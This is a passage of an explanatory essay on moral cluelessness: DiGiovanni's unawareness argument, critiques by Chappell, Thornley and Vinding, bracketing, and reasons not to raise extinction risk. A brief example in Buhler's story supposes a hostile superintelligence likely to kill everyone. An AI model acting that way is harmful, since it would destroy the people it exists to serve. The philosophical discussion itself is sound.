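The argument would prove too much if it also implied that people have no good reason to boil water to kill germs. DiGiovanni therefore gives two conditions that together make it reasonable to trust an intuitive comparison: we need a deep understanding of the mechanism that produces the consequences, and evidence of consistent success in similar cases. Boiling water meets both. His conditions resemble those that Kahneman and Klein gave for expert intuition, namely a regular environment and practice with feedback.

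The claim that survival does more good than harm has neither a well-understood mechanism nor an adequate record of success to justify it without a test. The main mechanism proposed is that people who know more and reflect for longer will use their power well, but nobody knows what digital workers would feel, or how much happiness a mind designed to be happy could have. The historical decline of violence and poverty, which optimists can cite as a record of success, covers a few centuries on one planet, and the same period saw the growth of factory farming.

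The claim that survival does more harm than good is no better justified than the opposite claim. Biologists understand how selection favours fast beetles at the edge of a population, but nobody knows whether selection would work against compassion among our descendants, or whether the resulting world would contain more bad than good. Pessimistic forecasters have not been consistently right either, as Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine show.

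DiGiovanni presents the conditions as sufficient for trust, so either claim could fail them and still be justified on other grounds, such as an explicit model. He replies that such models are too sensitive to arbitrary inputs. Preventing a nuclear war would save many people now alive from terrible deaths, and this narrower claim easily meets the conditions. We know what nuclear weapons do to a city and how people live in cities that aren't attacked.

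### Objections to each premise

DiGiovanni lists the objections he has met beside the premises they attack. These are some of the main ones:

| Premise | Objection | DiGiovanni's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | We always have to choose something, so no two actions are incomparable | Having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either choice |
| First | We can compare actions by rules of thumb | We need grounds for thinking that a rule tracks the total consequences |
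| First | People with gaps in their preferences can trade their way to a worse result | The objection relies on a principle less plausible than the premise |
| Second | Our intuitions are at least slightly better than chance | The evidence for this is weak, and biases may outweigh it |
| Third | Effects we haven't thought of cancel out | Each discovery changes what we should expect from the rest, which upsets the balance |
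| Second and third | Everyday decisions also involve unawareness | Everyday comparisons rarely depend on arbitrary details |

In the objection about trading, someone owns A+, which is slightly better than A, and can't compare either of them with B. They may swap A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with A when they could have kept A+. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes people must judge each choice separately from the others. Someone who remembers giving up A+ can refuse the second swap. In any case, nobody can trade extinction back for survival, so the problem would arise mainly for a donor who kept switching between projects.

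The objection about chance is harder to dismiss. If someone's intuition about the sign were right 51% of the time, acting on it would gain 0.02 on average in the example where survival is worth +1 or −1. But nobody has measured how often such intuitions are right. If the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the average result could range from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.1. Forecasters' track record gives some reason for confidence on questions about the next 25 years, but very little on questions about the next million.

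### Chappell's fallibilism

Chappell rejects the argument as a whole in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be justified even if it might be wrong. He is more confident that DiGiovanni's conclusion is false than that all three premises are true, because the conclusion implies that we have no impartial reason to prefer peace to nuclear war. A person who is 80% sure of each of three independent premises should be only 51% sure that all three are true, so even a fairly convincing argument can warrant less confidence than the belief it contradicts.

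Chappell also disputes the second premise. He distinguishes how to arrive at a probability from which probability the evidence supports. The second question may have a precise answer even if nobody has a reliable way to find it. That is possible, but it is little help when one person puts the chance of a good future at 40%, another puts it at 60%, and each thinks the evidence supports their number.

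He considers cluelessness an extreme claim because it means that nobody could form a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's claim is weaker, since he has conceded that people with much more evidence and better models of the universe could plausibly compare some actions.

Chappell argues against the first premise with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't say whether a holiday in the Alps is better than one at the beach, and adding $20 to either wouldn't settle it. Someone puts the two tickets in separate bags at random, then adds $20 to the bag on the right. You should take the right-hand bag, even though you know you couldn't compare the two bags if you saw the tickets. The $20 is a reason to take that bag, and you have no reason to take the other. Chappell thinks the life that an action visibly saves is likewise a reason to act, and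 that ignorance about the action's later effects is not a reason against it.

The example resembles simple cluelessness more than complex cluelessness. Each ticket is equally likely to be in each bag, so whatever the holidays are worth, the right-hand bag is worth $20 more on average, and even maximality would recommend it. But saving humanity changes what the far future contains, and on some reasonable estimates the harm from that change far exceeds the visible benefit. Chappell accepts that cases with known considerations on both sides are less straightforward and require a judgment call.

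To help with those cases, he proposes a principle he calls Value Correlation, which holds that an action's visible value predicts its long-run value. Under this principle, saving a life or giving people more freedom is more likely to have good distant effects than bad ones, though there will be many exceptions. Nuclear war is more likely to be bad in the long run.

Buhler answers with Anti-Richard, a counterpart to his imaginary Alice. Anti-Richard judges that starting a nuclear war would be good on balance, because the survivors might be more peaceful or aliens with better values might replace us. Chappell replies, as in their earlier exchange, that no neutral procedure could show whose judgment to trust.

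Buhler's objection to Value Correlation is more specific. He suspects that Chappell thinks humanity's harm to farmed animals outweighs its effects on humans. If so, and if visible value were decisive, Chappell would have to favour human extinction, which he doesn't. So he must regard the correlation as one consideration among many, and he still needs a way to weigh them.

Historians could test a modest version of Value Correlation. They could list projects from 1850 to 1920 that looked beneficial within five years, such as sewers, railways and new farm machinery, alongside others that looked harmful. People who didn't compile the list could then judge what effects each project had had after a century. If the projects that looked beneficial usually had better later effects, that would support the principle on that timescale. It still wouldn't show whether humanity's visible effects are good,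 because that depends on how much animals count.

### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum's 2026 competition for critiques of the unawareness argument attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who also works on cluelessness. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and a writer called "Impartial Partially" each won $1,500. In *Announcing*, the organizers had offered up to $50,000 more for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. The judges didn't award that prize, because none of the essays changed their minds significantly. DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own work, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument survived, but they did explain in detail what they found persuasive.

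Thornley argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because people can let chance decide between actions. Suppose someone's credence in a good future ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and they can choose between three projects. Project A helps only if the future is good, B helps only if it is bad, and C always helps a little:

| | Value if the future is good | Value if it is bad | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.9 |
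|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Project C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C can't be ranked against A or B, since each of them is worse than C at some probability in the range. But C is never the best option, and the coin toss beats it at every probability. The person is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to C, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley recommends avoiding actions that aren't best at any probability in the range, and choosing one that is uniquely best at one or more.

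This advice doesn't settle whether to reduce extinction risk. If survival is worth either +1 or −1, and someone's credence that it is worth +1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, preventing extinction is uniquely best at 0.6 and doing nothing is uniquely best at 0.4, so the advice permits both. Clifton called the argument "really neat", but thought that being best on one probability was very weak support for an action that might look terrible on another. He also doubted that people could identify such actions in practice, and that they must prefer a random choice between two actions to a third action when neither of the two is better than the third.

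Vinding attacked maximality because one dissenting probability can veto an otherwise overwhelming case. If someone's credence in a good future ranges from 0.499 to 0.9, the expected value of survival ranges from −0.002 to +0.8, and maximality gives no verdict. Raising the lower end to 0.501 produces a full preference for survival. Vinding thinks a preference should come in degrees instead. One measure he suggests is

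degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

where the midpoints and half-widths are those of the actions' ranges of expected value. If B is doing nothing, with a value of exactly 0, the first credence gives a preference for survival of 0.399/0.401, or about 0.995 out of 1. A credence from 0.45 to 0.65 gives 0.5, and one from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.

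The measure avoids the sudden jump, but in this example it always favors the same option as an ordinary calculation using the midpoint of the range. Anyone who thought a single probability was arbitrary may think the midpoint is arbitrary too. Clifton doubted that people could locate the ends of their ranges well enough to use the measure. Mogensen pointed out that whether to prefer A to B is a yes-or-no question, and wanted Vinding to explain how degrees would answer it.

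Clifton also objected that consequences which are the same for both actions can reverse the measure's verdict. Here are three estimates of each action's value, before and after adding such a background:

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared background | −3 | 3 | −3 | |
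| A with background | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| B with background | −2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

The option with the higher midpoint changes from A to B. The background could be events in a galaxy that neither action affects, so a donor using this measure might have to estimate what happens there before deciding whether to fund pandemic prevention.

### Where the line falls

Buhler's own entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, made the judges' shortlist. It is a short story about passengers who have to get off a train before their preferences become arbitrary. In the story, everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so the only question is whether an action makes it less likely. At the first station, the choice is whether to press a button that would certainly end humanity. Later stations involve stopping a hostile superintelligence, stopping a national leader from starting a nuclear war, and trying to interest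 a government in nuclear risk.

The choices become harder when humanity might survive a disaster and be safer afterwards. Suppose the later risk of extinction is 20% without a war, and the war has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the survivors learn enough to reduce the later risk to 19%, the total risk with the war is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.19, or about 19.8%, so preventing the war would make extinction slightly more likely. If the war leaves survivors poorer and more hostile, and the later risk rises to 21%, the total is about 21.8%, and prevention helps. Prevention reduces the total risk unless surviving the war would lower the later risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A hostile superintelligence with a 99% chance of killing everyone doesn't create this difficulty, because there would probably be no survivors to learn from it.

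The story shows that DiGiovanni's third premise can't hold for every imaginable choice, and he doesn't claim that it does. One reader objected that the clear cases are clear only because the descriptions of the buttons include their consequences. Buhler offered the superintelligence as a case where the outcome is uncertain but the choice is still easy. The passenger who knows the route best admits that she can't say where, between that case and real decisions, our understanding becomes too coarse. But a blurred boundary doesn't make every case borderline, just as someone can know that it is dark at midnight without knowing exactly when dusk ends.

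### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Bracketing is a way of making decisions by considering only the consequences that we can judge. Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed two versions in 2025. In the bottom-up version, we leave out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of people whose total welfare we can compare between the options, and choose an option if it is better for every such group.

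The two can conflict. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, discusses a case with three people, two options and an unknown fact whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

| | A, if the fact is true | A, if it is false | B, if the fact is true | B, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third person | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
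| Total | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |

A is clearly better for the first person. For the second and third, the better option depends on the unknown probability, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them out and chooses A. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because B's total is certain to be 20, compared with 11 for A. Kollin and his co-authors prefer the top-down version for this reason. *Impartial Partially* defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people, and only the first person has a clear stake in the choice.

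DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version. Mogensen was less convinced. If we call whoever would receive 20 under B "Twiggy", A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the verdict depends on how we pick out individuals. It is also hard to accept that an impartial altruist should knowingly give up nine units of total welfare for the sake of one.

Bracketing might give a reason to prevent extinction without any view about the far future. People alive today would clearly be better off if they weren't killed, and if we can't judge the effects on everyone else, we leave those effects out. The benefit is then about as large as that of any other large rescue, because we don't count the 10^16 future lives in the usual argument.

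Even this modest verdict is open to doubt. If humanity survives the next decade, farms will breed billions more chickens, some of whose lives will clearly be bad, and those lives would count against survival. DiGiovanni makes a related point about donations to a malaria charity, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If extinction prevention also has clear winners and losers in the far future, weighing them against each other will still be difficult after the unclear cases are left out.

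### Choosing while in doubt

DiGiovanni thinks that people who reject his argument should say which premise they reject, because it affects what they should do. Someone who thinks the foreseeable consequences are enough to justify an action should probably work on present problems, for example by buying malaria nets. Someone who trusts best guesses about all consequences should take even strange considerations into account, which could mean studying alien values. Someone who accepts his first two premises but thinks the third doesn't apply to some cautious steps, such as saving money until the evidence improves, should take those steps.

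People can also look for aims that several moral views share. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applied bracketing to moral views instead of people. If impartial altruism can't rank two actions, it gives no reason to choose one over the other, and a person can follow the other views they find plausible. Many of those views include duties to protect people from violent death, to keep agreements and to be honest. These duties support preventing wars and pandemics whether or not anyone can judge the effects over the next million years. But they don't show that preventing extinction deserves more money than preventing a disaster that would kill a tenth as many people.

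Vinding recommends doing research to improve our estimates and building up money and skills that people can later use for many purposes. Optimists and pessimists could both want this. But it would not satisfy someone who fully accepts the unawareness argument, because research and saving also have distant consequences that nobody can foresee.

### Why doubters do not recommend raising the risk

Doubt about whether survival is good is no reason to make extinction more likely. If the expected value of survival compared with extinction ranges from −0.2 to +0.2, so does the expected value of extinction compared with survival. Impartial altruism then favors neither survival nor extinction, and almost every other moral view forbids killing people.

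A convinced pessimist can't use this argument. If their credence in a good future is between 0.1 and 0.3, the expected value of survival is between −0.8 and −0.4, which is always negative. They still have strong reasons not to act on that conclusion. The voter in the Forum's debate who expected a bad future cited rules against lying and killing. An attempt to cause extinction might also fail and leave survivors in a crueller world, which many pessimists would consider worse than either extinction or the present. Pessimists also need other people's cooperation to reduce suffering, and they would lose it if those people had reason to fear them.

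Another reason is the chance of being wrong when others have considered the same act and rejected it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one does is

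1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If 20 people independently judge a harmful act, each is right 95% of the time, and any of them may act alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will mistakenly go ahead. The person who acts will also tend to be the one whose judgment is furthest off. If two people had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of harm would fall to 26%, and if three had to, to about 8%. Someone who alone favours an act that others could also have taken should therefore treat the others' restraint as evidence against it.

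The unilateralist's curse also applies to reducing extinction risk, since one wealthy donor can fund a project that everyone else thinks is harmful. But other people can usually stop or reverse such a project once they notice the mistake, whereas extinction is irreversible. Requiring agreement also protects less if people's errors are correlated.
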